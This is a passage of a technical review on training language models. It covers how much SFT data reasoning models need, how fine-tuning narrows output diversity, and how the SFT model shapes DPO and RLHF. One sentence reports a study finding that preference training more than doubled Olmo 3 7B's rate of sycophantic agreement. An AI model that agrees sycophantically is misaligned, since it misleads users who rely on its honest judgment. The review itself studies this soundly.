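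This difference affects what can be concluded from s1. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which builds on s1, infers from its 1,000 examples that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained weights. But the examples could equally have drawn on something the Qwen model learned in post-training. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on the same data before and after its post-training would help separate these explanations. Vergara-Browne and colleagues started from pretrained models when they measured how little information a task needs, but they tested school mathematics, which is far easier than AIME.

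Weaker starting models gained less or ended much lower. When Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on LIMO's data, it reached 9.2% on AIME24 and 65.2% on MATH500. They attribute the newer model's higher scores to better pretraining data. The two models have the same architecture, but both are chat models, so their post-training may differ too. Size also mattered within the Qwen2.5 family, where AIME24 accuracy after training ranged from 2.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 68.3% for the 72-billion-parameter model.

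Training on LIMI's trajectories raised the AgencyBench score of GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller version of GLM-4.5 with 106 billion parameters, from 17.0% to 34.3%. This gain of 17 points is well below the larger model's 28, and GLM-4.5 scored higher than 34.3% even without the new training. A developer with a small model can't expect LIMO's or LIMI's results from the same data.

### Random examples, and more of them

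None of these comparisons with larger datasets shows whether careful selection was necessary. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this with the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*. They drew examples from a public collection of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, removed those with wrong answers, and trained the model on the rest for five passes. They also sorted the AIME24 questions into four easy, ten medium, twelve hard and four extremely hard, based on how well existing models did on them.

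| Examples | Medium questions | Hard questions | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8% | 1.0% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| 500 | 82.5% | 11.5% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.4% | 28.4% | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 92.5% | 38.5% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 91.3% | 47.9% | 62.9% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 52.1% | 66.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.8% | 49.0% | 63.8% |

Fine-tuning on a thousand examples nearly solved the medium questions, and more data hardly helped. On hard questions, accuracy kept rising up to 10,000 examples, with diminishing returns much like the power law for ordinary fine-tuning tasks. Accuracy on extremely hard questions stayed at or near zero at every dataset size.

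Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of steps. If a solution needs several steps that succeed independently, the chance of solving the whole problem is the product of the chances for each step. They split one hard geometry question into four parts, on which LIMO's model succeeded 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time. The product is 19%, and the model solved the full question in one of eight attempts. Small improvements in the reliability of each step make a large difference in long solutions. Raising each step's success rate from 90% to 95% raises the chance of completing ten steps from 35% to 60%.

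To test curation, the team selected about 1,000 examples whose questions most resembled the hard test questions. The model trained on them scored 33.6% on those test questions, compared with 28.4% for the ordinary mixed set. Training on 2,000 ordinary examples gave 38.5%, ten points above the ordinary mixed set (the paper's text gives the gain as 7%). Adding data helped more than curation, even though the team had used the test questions to choose the curated examples. But there were only twelve hard questions, each worth 8.3 points, so neither gain is precise.

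The subject of the training examples made little difference. Models trained on 1,000 examples from a single field, such as algebra or geometry, averaged between 51.0% and 58.6% on AIME24. Choosing the examples least like the test questions lowered the average to 49.6%, so a poor selection can reduce scores more than a good one raises them.

Sun and colleagues also retested the published models, giving each eight attempts per question. LIMO averaged 53.8% and s1.1 averaged 56.3%, about the same as the 55.7% they got from training on their own 1,000 uncurated examples. OpenThinker-32B, trained from the same Qwen model on 114,000 examples, averaged 64.2%. Ye and colleagues had found the opposite order, with LIMO ahead of OpenThoughts.

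Part of the reversal may come from differences between versions of LIMO. Its developers later replaced the original 817 examples with the 800 that produced the 63.3% result, and Sun and colleagues probably tested the earlier model. Poor training settings for OpenThoughts could also have contributed. In Ye and colleagues' results, training on its 114,000 examples lowered accuracy on an elementary mathematics test from 56.7% to 39.0%, which is strange because the examples include plenty of mathematics.

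### Why the results differ

Both groups raised the same model from about 15% to well over 50% on AIME24 with 1,000 examples or fewer, and both got further gains by adding more examples. They disagree about whether careful selection produced the initial gain.

The style of the solutions explains much of the difference in accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that training on short solutions, or on a Gemini model's solutions to the s1 questions, gave lower accuracy than training on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. In their retest, the original s1 scored 35.8%, about 20 points below s1.1. LIMO also scored solutions higher for length and signs of checking. Once every candidate solution is long, correct and written by a strong reasoning model, selecting among them may add little.

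The "random" examples were also not entirely random, because Sun and colleagues balanced the set across fields and used the longest solutions for their main results. Long solutions tend to belong to difficult problems, so the set may already have had much of the difficulty that Ye and colleagues filtered for. The result is therefore a good argument against elaborate curation, but a weaker one against choosing hard problems.

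Models trained on more examples also received more parameter updates, which complicates the case for more data. Five passes in batches of 32 give about 160 updates with 1,000 examples and over 3,000 with 20,000. With 100 examples, the model gets at most 20 updates, which may be why it did worse than the one it started from. The results of *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling* suggest that training longer on fewer examples could have produced some of the benefit that Sun and colleagues attribute to more examples.

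The disagreement also depends on whether a model must answer correctly on the first try or only once in several attempts. LIMO's model answered about 88% of the AIME24 questions correctly at least once in eight attempts, but its average accuracy was 25 points lower. With eight attempts, DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% and LIMO's starting model 33%. A few hundred examples can therefore be enough for a model to find most of the answers within several attempts, which matters if reinforcement learning follows, but getting them right on the first try takes more training.

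An experiment to settle the remaining questions would train the base and post-trained versions of the same model on curated and randomly chosen problems of equal difficulty, with one model writing all the solutions. It would vary the number of examples and the number of training updates separately, repeat each run several times, and use far more than 30 test questions.

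## Variety in the responses and variety in what the model says

When simplescaling kept its 1,000 questions and replaced only the solutions, the model's score on one AIME exam more than doubled. Responses therefore matter separately from prompts. *From Macro to Micro* (Li et al.) varied both and compared the effects.

### Varying prompts and responses at three levels

They pooled 117,000 prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, LIMA and ShareGPT, a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations. To keep quality roughly constant, they discarded the original responses and had one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, write new ones. They then built datasets from this pool and controlled their variety at three levels:

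- *Meaning.* They grouped texts with similar embeddings into about 2,000 clusters and drew examples from more or fewer of them.
- *Tags.* A model labelled each text with its subject and purpose, as in *#InsTag*, and the researchers included more or fewer of about 5,000 kinds of tag.
- *Tokens.* They included more or fewer different tokens of middling frequency.

At the token level, Li and colleagues counted only tokens that occur between 10 and 500 times in the pool, because more frequent ones are mostly articles, prepositions and word fragments, and rarer ones are mostly names, loanwords and typos. Controlling variety is harder here than at the cluster level, since a text belongs to one cluster but often contains more than 20 of these tokens. To reduce variety, their program repeatedly removes the example with the most tokens found in no other example. Once the number of different tokens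 reaches the target, it fills the dataset from the remaining examples, first with those that add missing tokens and then with those whose tokens are still rare in the selection. In a cookery dataset, an answer with "blanch", "ferment" and "gelatine" would add more variety than another answer about boiling an egg.

The researchers applied each method to prompts and to responses, usually building seven datasets per method and size, from the least varied to the most. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on each dataset and used Nemotron to compare its answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 means the two models were equally good. The table shows the rise in score, in points, from the least to the most varied dataset, estimated by fitting a straight line.

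| Examples | Prompts, meaning | Prompts, tags | Prompts, tokens | Responses, meaning | Responses, tags | Responses, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.37 | 4.93 | −5.45 | 0.73 | 3.61 | 5.35 |
| 20,000 | 1.67 | 3.75 | −2.83 | 0.97 | 1.71 | 6.68 |
| 30,000 | 1.45 | 2.07 | −1.80 | 0.59 | 2.00 | 10.06 |

Varying the response tokens brought the largest gain at every dataset size. With 10,000 examples, its gain was barely larger than that from varying the prompts' tags, but with 30,000 it was almost five times as large. But each method has its own least and most varied datasets, so the gains don't come from equal increases in variety.

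Li and colleagues suggest that response tokens matter most because the model trains on them directly, and that varying them makes overfitting less likely. They think varied prompt tokens lowered scores because a model needs to see recurring patterns in prompts. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them. The least varied datasets may also have done badly because the pruning removed whole subjects with specialised vocabulary.

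### Measures of response diversity that disagree

The researchers also calculated the entropy of the tokens in each dataset:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here p_i is token i's share of all tokens, so entropy is high when a dataset uses many tokens fairly evenly. The correlation between response entropy and the score was 0.58 for datasets of 10,000 examples, 0.62 for 20,000 and 0.76 for 30,000. For prompt entropy, the correlation was only 0.04, 0.13 and 0.25.

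Other measures of response diversity gave the opposite result. Among the datasets of 10,000 examples, the score had a correlation of −0.47 with the share of distinct words and −0.44 with the average distance between response embeddings. The first correlation may be a side effect of length, because longer responses repeat more words and also went with higher scores (a correlation of 0.73). The second is harder to dismiss, since datasets whose responses differed more in meaning tended to do worse. Advice to make responses more diverse can therefore be good or bad, depending on the measure.

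When Li and colleagues kept the average response near 500 tokens, more varied tokens still raised scores, so length doesn't explain the main result. Because Nemotron both wrote the training responses and judged the results, they also checked whether Nemotron's scores were biased toward models that imitated it well. Scores from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B showed similar trends. Scores on MMLU and LiveBench, which need no judge, also rose with token variety when the researchers trained Llama-3 8B.

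One check raises doubts about whether richer content is the whole cause. If it were, counting whole words instead of tokens should have worked too, but when the researchers tried this, more variety brought no clear gain. They suggest that the units must match those the model trains on. But variety still helped, if less steadily, when they chose data with Llama-2's tokenizer and trained Llama-3 8B, which divides text differently.

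### Uniform style with varied content

Style and content can vary separately, so LIMA's preference for responses in a uniform style need not conflict with the advice to vary responses. A hundred numbered lists in the same friendly tone would contain very varied tokens if they covered poaching, fermenting, allergies and kitchen repairs. If all hundred responses explained how to boil an egg, their content would vary little, even if they included a list, a limerick and a stern lecture.

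The datasets in *From Macro to Micro* probably resemble the hundred lists, because one model wrote every response. LIMA also combined varied subjects with a roughly uniform style, so the two sets of results are compatible. A developer can follow both by keeping the assistant's style consistent while varying the subjects it covers.

Neither project tested uniform style on its own. Li and colleagues repeated the token experiment with the original responses, written by people and several models, and token variety again helped. In a preliminary comparison, models trained on the original responses did worse than those trained on Nemotron's, but Nemotron's answers may have been better. A direct test would have one model answer the same prompts with the same content, once in a single style and once in several, and then compare the assistants trained on each set.

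Even very varied responses across a dataset don't guarantee varied answers to one prompt, because most datasets pair each prompt with a single response.

### Following Olmo 3 through its training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this second kind of variety. They used Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published the training data and the model from each stage of training. Three lines of models start from the same base model:

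- *Think* produces reasoning before its answer. Its SFT data has about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
- *Instruct* answers directly. Its SFT data has about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, with reasoning traces removed and examples of calling software functions added. It then goes through the same kinds of later training.
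- *RL-Zero* skips SFT and DPO, and consists of six models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt from 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories. They removed Think's reasoning before measuring, so the results describe only its final answers. Their main measure of semantic diversity is the average cosine distance between pairs of answers, after a separate model has turned each answer into an embedding:

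$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

K is the number of answers and e_i is the embedding of answer i. D is 0 if all the embeddings are the same. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. For example, 16 answers at a distance of 0.12 from one another count as about 1.9 different answers. Another measure counts distinct word sequences, adjusted for length, and a third uses a classifier to check whether answers imply or contradict each other.

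On average, the distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in Instruct. The effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The next table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
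| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came in SFT. Instruct was more varied after SFT, and a large part of its loss came later, in DPO, but the two models ended up similarly diverse. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the SFT data influences when and how suddenly a model loses diversity, but not how much it ends up with. RL-Zero kept far more diversity, but its models scored only 50–61% on GSM8K, against 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

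In some tasks, responses became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. For stories, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model's word-sequence score may be low because base models often repeat themselves in long texts. Varied wording is therefore a poor sign that a model offers different ideas.

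The average losses also hide a pattern. Grouping the individual tasks gives the following figures:

| Tasks | Lost in SFT, Think | Lost in SFT, Instruct | Kept at the end, Think | Kept at the end, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (3) | 68% | 27% | 33% | 34% |
| Mathematics (3) | 58% | 19% | 45% | 45% |
| Code (3) | 68% | 48% | 32% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 66% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| IFEval | 45% | 51% | 56% | 44% |
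| Open-ended requests and stories (4) | 60% | 56% | 39% | 32% |

Instruct's SFT model kept much more diversity than Think's in mathematics, summaries and TruthfulQA, but only slightly more on open-ended requests, where users are most likely to want variety. The gap between 62% and 38% is therefore weak evidence that using many sources keeps a general assistant's answers varied.

### Wrong answers and narrower right ones

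Losing diversity can be an improvement. If a base model gives 16 different answers to a sum and 15 are wrong, training should make its answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones, to separate the loss of wrong answers from a loss of variety among good ones.

On GSM8K, the average distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The second drop is about 70% as large as the first, so removing wrong answers accounts for less than half of the loss. The correct answers also became more alike in how they explain the solution, since their final numbers are the same.

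Karouzos and colleagues attribute 57–64% of the loss in mathematics to this genuine narrowing, along with 83% on IFEval, 38% on the coding benchmark MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. But their own measurements give 62–65% for MBPP, so the 38% may be the share due to removing wrong answers. Program structure also narrowed considerably on MBPP. The average difference between correct programs, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct. It hardly changed on HumanEval.

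The method also has a selection problem, because it can measure variety among correct answers only on questions a model gets right at least twice. The base model solves fewer hard questions, so its average comes from an easier set than Think's. If easy questions allow less variety, the comparison understates how much training narrowed the correct answers. This matters most on HumanEval, where the base model was right at most 18% of the time.

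In the same data, Instruct's SFT model was also more diverse than Think's when only correct answers were counted. It kept 73–97% of the base model's diversity on the three mathematics tests, while Think's SFT model kept 43–55%. This suggests that Instruct's greater diversity was not just a result of its lower accuracy in mathematics.

Developers can gain less from sampling a model repeatedly when its answers vary less. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers (majority voting) raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison is between models of similar accuracy. On algebra, RL-Zero-Math and Think with its reasoning suppressed both got about 49% right on one attempt. RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were twice as varied, and majority voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

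Agreement between a model's answers doesn't help when its most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, the base model gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 28.5% of questions, compared with 19.3% for Think and 19.6% for Instruct. Here training made correct answers harder to find by sampling, which is worse than losing only alternative wordings.

### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the SFT data

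Instruct's SFT stage starts from Think's SFT model rather than the base model, so the 38% loss is the combined result of two rounds of training. Think's SFT left 38% of the base model's diversity, and training on Instruct's data then raised this to 62%. Nobody knows how much diversity the base model would have lost from training on Instruct's data alone.

The two datasets differ in content as well as in number of sources, since Think's data contains long reasoning traces, while Instruct's leaves them out and adds function calls. The Olmo developers chose this data to build useful models. Karouzos and colleagues observed the results but did not assign the data at random or vary one feature at a time, and they tested only one model family, at one size.

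Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that Instruct's recovery partly reflects retraining a model that had already lost diversity. But they advise developers who value diversity to avoid using only one or two teacher models. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but it goes beyond what this comparison can support. To test it, a developer could have one, two, four or eight teachers write responses to the same prompts, then fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each version.

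The shared starting point also weakens the conclusion that different SFT data leads to the same final diversity. Both lines went through Think's SFT stage and ended with the same kind of reinforcement learning, so their similar results may be weak evidence about models trained entirely separately.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made the answers more alike. They gave Think an empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer directly. They write that this restored no diversity on any task, but in their results semantic distance in summaries roughly doubled, from 0.161 to 0.323 on TL;DR and from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN/DailyMail. The summaries also became much worse. On CNN/DailyMail, the share that a judge preferred to the reference summary fell from 98% to 50%. Diversity stayed low on most other tasks, so the loss seems to come mainly from what the model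 learned, and turning off its reasoning is a poor way to fix it.

### Stories and contested questions

The trade-off between quality and diversity is clearest in creative writing. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in both Think and Instruct, but a judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time. A user who asks for one story gets a better one, but if thirty students in a class each ask for a story, the results may be hard to tell apart.

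If a model gives similar answers on contested topics, it may have adopted one default perspective. Diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts about such topics, fell by 78% in both lines. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that two teachers can't represent the range of views these prompts require, but Instruct, which had additional sources, ended with the same loss of diversity.

It is unclear how many opinions were lost along with this diversity. A base model may answer a question about immigration with a news report, a forum quarrel or something unrelated, and all of this variety counts as diversity. PRISM's prompts have no correct answers, so the researchers could not remove the useless responses as they did for mathematics. If an assistant described several positions in every answer, sixteen of its answers would be very similar, even though each would show the reader more than one view.

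The contradiction classifier gives a more mixed result. Its score is 1 if answers are neutral towards one another and higher if they tend to contradict each other. On PRISM, the score fell from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in Think and 0.95 in Instruct. Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly on balance, which could reflect either different opinions or inconsistency.

Karouzos and colleagues distinguish statistical variety from the presence of different perspectives, but measured only the first. To study the second, researchers would have to identify the positions people hold on an issue and check which ones appear in the model's answers. They also cite *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that language models' outputs were less diverse than the results of a basic web search.

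### Changing the loss to preserve alternatives

A developer who can't collect several responses to each prompt can change how strongly SFT favours the one available. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the loss of diversity to the model neglecting rare patterns in the SFT data and forgetting some of the variety it learned in pretraining. They combine an existing remedy for each cause.

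The remedy for forgetting is GEM, which Li, Chen and colleagues proposed alongside their analysis of how SFT pushes down valid alternatives. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM is equivalent to ordinary SFT on a sharpened version of the model's probabilities:

$$p^{\beta}(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_z p(z)^{1/\beta}},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

Suppose the model gives the token in the data a probability of 0.9 and an alternative 0.1. Ordinary SFT changes their scores in proportion to the gap between the first probability and 1, which is 0.1. With β = 0.5, the sharpened probabilities are about 0.988 and 0.012, so the gap is only 0.012. Training then barely changes the scores, and the alternative keeps most of its probability.

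Ordinary SFT fits the egg demonstrations best when the model matches their mix of 75% lists and 25% prose. GEM with β = 0.5 fits best when the sharpened probabilities match that mix, which happens when the model writes lists 63% of the time and prose 37%. GEM therefore gives the less common format more weight than the demonstrations do. This is useful if prose is a good alternative, but GEM would also give more weight to a mistake that appeared in a minority of the demonstrations.

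For rare patterns, Klypa and Cherednichenko use focal loss, a method from image recognition that reduces the weight of tokens the model already predicts well. If p is the probability of the token in the data, focal loss multiplies the ordinary training step by

$$g(p,\gamma)=(1-p)^\gamma-\gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

With γ = 2, a token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 has about 3% of its usual influence, compared with about 116% for a token at 0.2 and about 107% for one at 0.01. Moderately difficult tokens therefore count slightly more than extremely unlikely ones, which are more often errors or oddities.

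Their combined method, Tempered Focal (TOFU) loss, applies this multiplier to GEM's training step. For the token in the data, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TOFU}}=-\,g(p,\gamma)\,\beta\log p^{\beta}$$

The multiplier uses the original probability p because sharpening makes small probabilities even smaller and would exaggerate the weight of difficult tokens. The method treats the multiplier as a fixed number during each step, so it changes the size of the step but not its direction.

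Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned nine models, including Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-13B and three mathematics models, on Alpaca and other datasets. They report that TOFU produced more diverse outputs than standard approaches, with competitive quality. They also tested factual knowledge and responses to harmful requests, because a model that gives less likely answers more often might also be wrong or unsafe more often.

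The benefit of such methods depends on which alternatives they preserve. The number of answers that are both good and meaningfully different is a better target than variety in tokens or wording. NoveltyBench, one of the tests Klypa and Cherednichenko used, was designed to measure this.

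## What the SFT model contributes to preference training

An answer that SFT has made rare can be hard for preference training to bring back, because the usual penalty for moving away from the SFT model keeps that answer's probability low.

### How the starting probabilities affect the result

RLHF looks for a policy π whose answers earn a high reward without straying too far from a *reference policy*, normally the SFT model. For a prompt x, it maximises

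$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

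Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

Suppose an SFT model can answer the egg question in three ways, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The table compares two SFT models that differ only in how they divide 40% of their probability between the adequate answer and the excellent one.

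| Answer | Reward | Multiplier | First model, before | First model, after | Second model, before | Second model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 1.00 | 60% | 35% | 60% | 28% |
| Adequate | 1 | 2.72 | 39% | 61% | 30% | 38% |
| Excellent | 2 | 7.39 | 1% | 4% | 10% | 34% |

The two models have similar average rewards before preference training, 0.41 and 0.50, but afterwards the averages are 0.70 and 1.06. A developer who compared only the SFT models' average scores could easily miss how far apart the models would be after preference training.

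A weaker penalty reduces the effect of the starting point. With β at 0.1, the excellent answer ends up with a probability above 99% from either start. But this assumes that the reward is accurate and that training reaches the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues explain that, in practice, the penalty keeps the policy close to the answers on which the reward model is reliable and helps preserve diversity.

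An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign an answer a probability of exactly zero, but one in a billion is almost as bad. With β at 1, such an answer would need a reward about 21 points higher to become as likely as one that started near 100%.

### Where the comparisons come from

The formula takes the reward as given, but developers have to estimate it from comparisons, and the SFT model affects those too. In the standard procedure, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and a labeller picks the better one. In the example, an excellent answer would appear in 2% of the first model's pairs and 19% of the second's. With nine answers per prompt, the most that InstructGPT's labellers ranked at once, the figures would be 9% and 61%. Training a reward model on the first model's answers would give it few excellent ones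 to learn from, so it might not learn how much better they are.

To derive DPO, Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards. This gives a loss that trains the policy directly:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

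Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the SFT model. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly have more influence on training.

Developers often reuse preference pairs written by other models. If the SFT model behind such a dataset isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the preferred answers so that the reference policy resembles the model that wrote the pairs.

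### Why DPO needs broader coverage than online methods

DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas online RLHF keeps sampling answers from the model as it changes. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that this difference affects how much the initial policy must cover. The paper assumes the initial policy generated the answers in the preference data, so the policy and the data have the same coverage.

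For DPO, they require *global coverage*, which means that a constant C exists such that, for every possible policy π,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

"Every possible policy" includes, for each possible answer, a policy that always gives that answer, so the initial policy must give each one a probability of at least 1/C. If C is 100, each answer needs a probability of at least 1%. Online RLHF needs only *local coverage*, where the limit applies to policies within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of the initial one.

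In the egg example, DPO can raise the probability of an answer that the SFT model never gives. Suppose the SFT model recommends a pan half the time and a microwave half the time, but never a toaster. The comparisons train DPO to favour the pan over the microwave by two to one. Policies with probabilities of 67%, 33% and 0% or 60%, 30% and 10% both fit that ratio, and they have the same DPO loss because no pair includes the toaster. An online method would sample the toaster answer from the second policy one time in ten, and the penalty would then push its probability back towards zero.

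Song and colleagues prove a stronger result than this example shows. Even if DPO has learned the rewards of the two covered answers almost perfectly, it can still produce a policy that gives probability to the third answer, which makes the penalised objective infinitely bad. For online RLHF, they also assume that the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits. Otherwise, an extreme score for the toaster could lead this method to a bad policy too.

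These are worst-case results. DPO often works even though a language model can write too many different texts for global coverage with a small C to be possible. One reason is that the model generalises from the answers in the pairs to similar ones. Song and colleagues show in a simplified linear model that DPO can raise the probability of a better answer missing from the data while lowering both answers in a pair. Online sampling helps the model avoid bad answers that the pairs omit, but it still needs a good SFT model, because an excellent answer with a probability of 1% comes up on average only once in a hundred samples.

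To reduce DPO's weakness, Song and colleagues developed HyPO, which adds unlabelled samples from the current model and uses them to penalise movement away from the SFT model. On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Divergence from the SFT model fell by 40% and 29%, respectively. These results support their account that training on fixed data alone leaves this movement unchecked. However, Song and colleagues did not vary the SFT model's coverage, so the experiment doesn't test how much coverage DPO needs.

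### From InstructGPT to Tülu 3

Early developers of assistants moved fairly quickly from demonstrations to preference data. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for InstructGPT before turning to rankings. In 2023, Meta stopped collecting SFT annotations for Llama 2 after 27,540 and moved its effort to preferences. These decisions show what the developers thought was worth paying for, but they don't establish how the final models would have changed with more or better demonstrations.

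Later open projects published scores for each stage. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes assistants built on Llama 3.1 base models. The developers began with SFT on about 939,000 prompts. They then collected answers from their SFT model and from other models, had them compared in pairs, and used 354,192 of the resulting examples for DPO. A final stage of reinforcement learning used rewards that a program can check.

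| Test | 8B after SFT | 8B after DPO | 70B after SFT | 70B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 76.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 62.3 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 48.6 | 46.3 |
| HumanEval (pass@10) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 94.4 | 89.0 |

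DPO raised the average score by about four points, and the last stage added at most 0.4. Over 40% of the 8B model's average gain came from its higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Mathematics also improved a lot, so DPO changed more than style. But it didn't improve factual recall or the chance of finding a working program within ten attempts, and it reversed some of SFT's safety gains.

This pattern fits the idea that DPO mostly changes how likely a model is to give each of the answers it can already produce. But it can't show how much the SFT data mattered, because the scores at each size, 8B and 70B, come from a single sequence of models.

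### Evidence that preference training can make up for weak SFT

A comparison in *Olmo 3* (2025) shows that a model can improve through preference training even when the preferred answers are no better than those it has already learned from. Most of the preference pairs for its reasoning model followed a method called delta learning, in which a strong model (here Qwen3 32B) writes the preferred answer and a much weaker one (Qwen3 0.6B) writes the rejected answer.

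When the Olmo developers continued SFT on only the preferred answers, scores fell on every test. DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised performance. The developers suspect that the preferred answers were weaker than the SFT data, so imitating them made the model worse, but that the model could still learn how to improve from the contrast with much worse answers. Reinforcement learning also gave consistently better results when it started from the DPO model instead of the SFT model.

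The SFT model wrote neither answer in these pairs, so preference data can bring in information from outside it. This is good evidence that DPO can improve a model beyond what more imitation would achieve. However, the Olmo team's SFT data was already strong, so the result doesn't show that DPO can make up for poor SFT data.

Preference data can also introduce faults. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Delta-learning pairs increased it more than GPT-judged pairs did. A flaw in the final model therefore may not come from the SFT data.

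Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied the quantity of SFT data instead. They divided a fixed number of examples between SFT and preference training, usually DPO, and trained Llama and Qwen base models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned one of four tasks: summarising, giving helpful answers, following explicit instructions or solving school mathematics problems.

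When there were fewer than 1,000 examples in total, using all of them for SFT worked best. With more examples, it was better to use more of them for preference training. On three of the four tasks, 1,250 demonstrations followed by 3,750 preference pairs did about as well as 15,000 demonstrations followed by 5,000 pairs, so the additional demonstrations of the same task seem to have added little.

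Skipping SFT hurt results, especially in mathematics. In one experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues kept the total at 10,000 examples and used 0, 100 or 1,000 of them for SFT. The number of preference pairs fell only from 10,000 to 9,000, so this is close to varying SFT while holding the preference stage fixed. They report that using less than 10% of the examples for SFT improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15–20%. Instruction following improved more gradually.

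To find out why, they read 50 answers to GSM8K questions. The base model often gave only a word or phrase, even when told to solve the problem step by step. DPO alone got it to show some working, but not in the required format. Training on 1,000 demonstrations largely taught it that format. The formula predicts this pattern if worked solutions are very unlikely under the reference policy. Reducing β also helped slightly, as expected if the penalty was limiting improvement.

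The results suggest that SFT must first make a useful kind of answer reasonably likely, and that comparisons may then help more than further demonstrations. But all the demonstrations matched the tested task, and a general assistant would need demonstrations for many kinds of request. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that, in mathematics, the best split was only modestly better than spending the whole budget on SFT.

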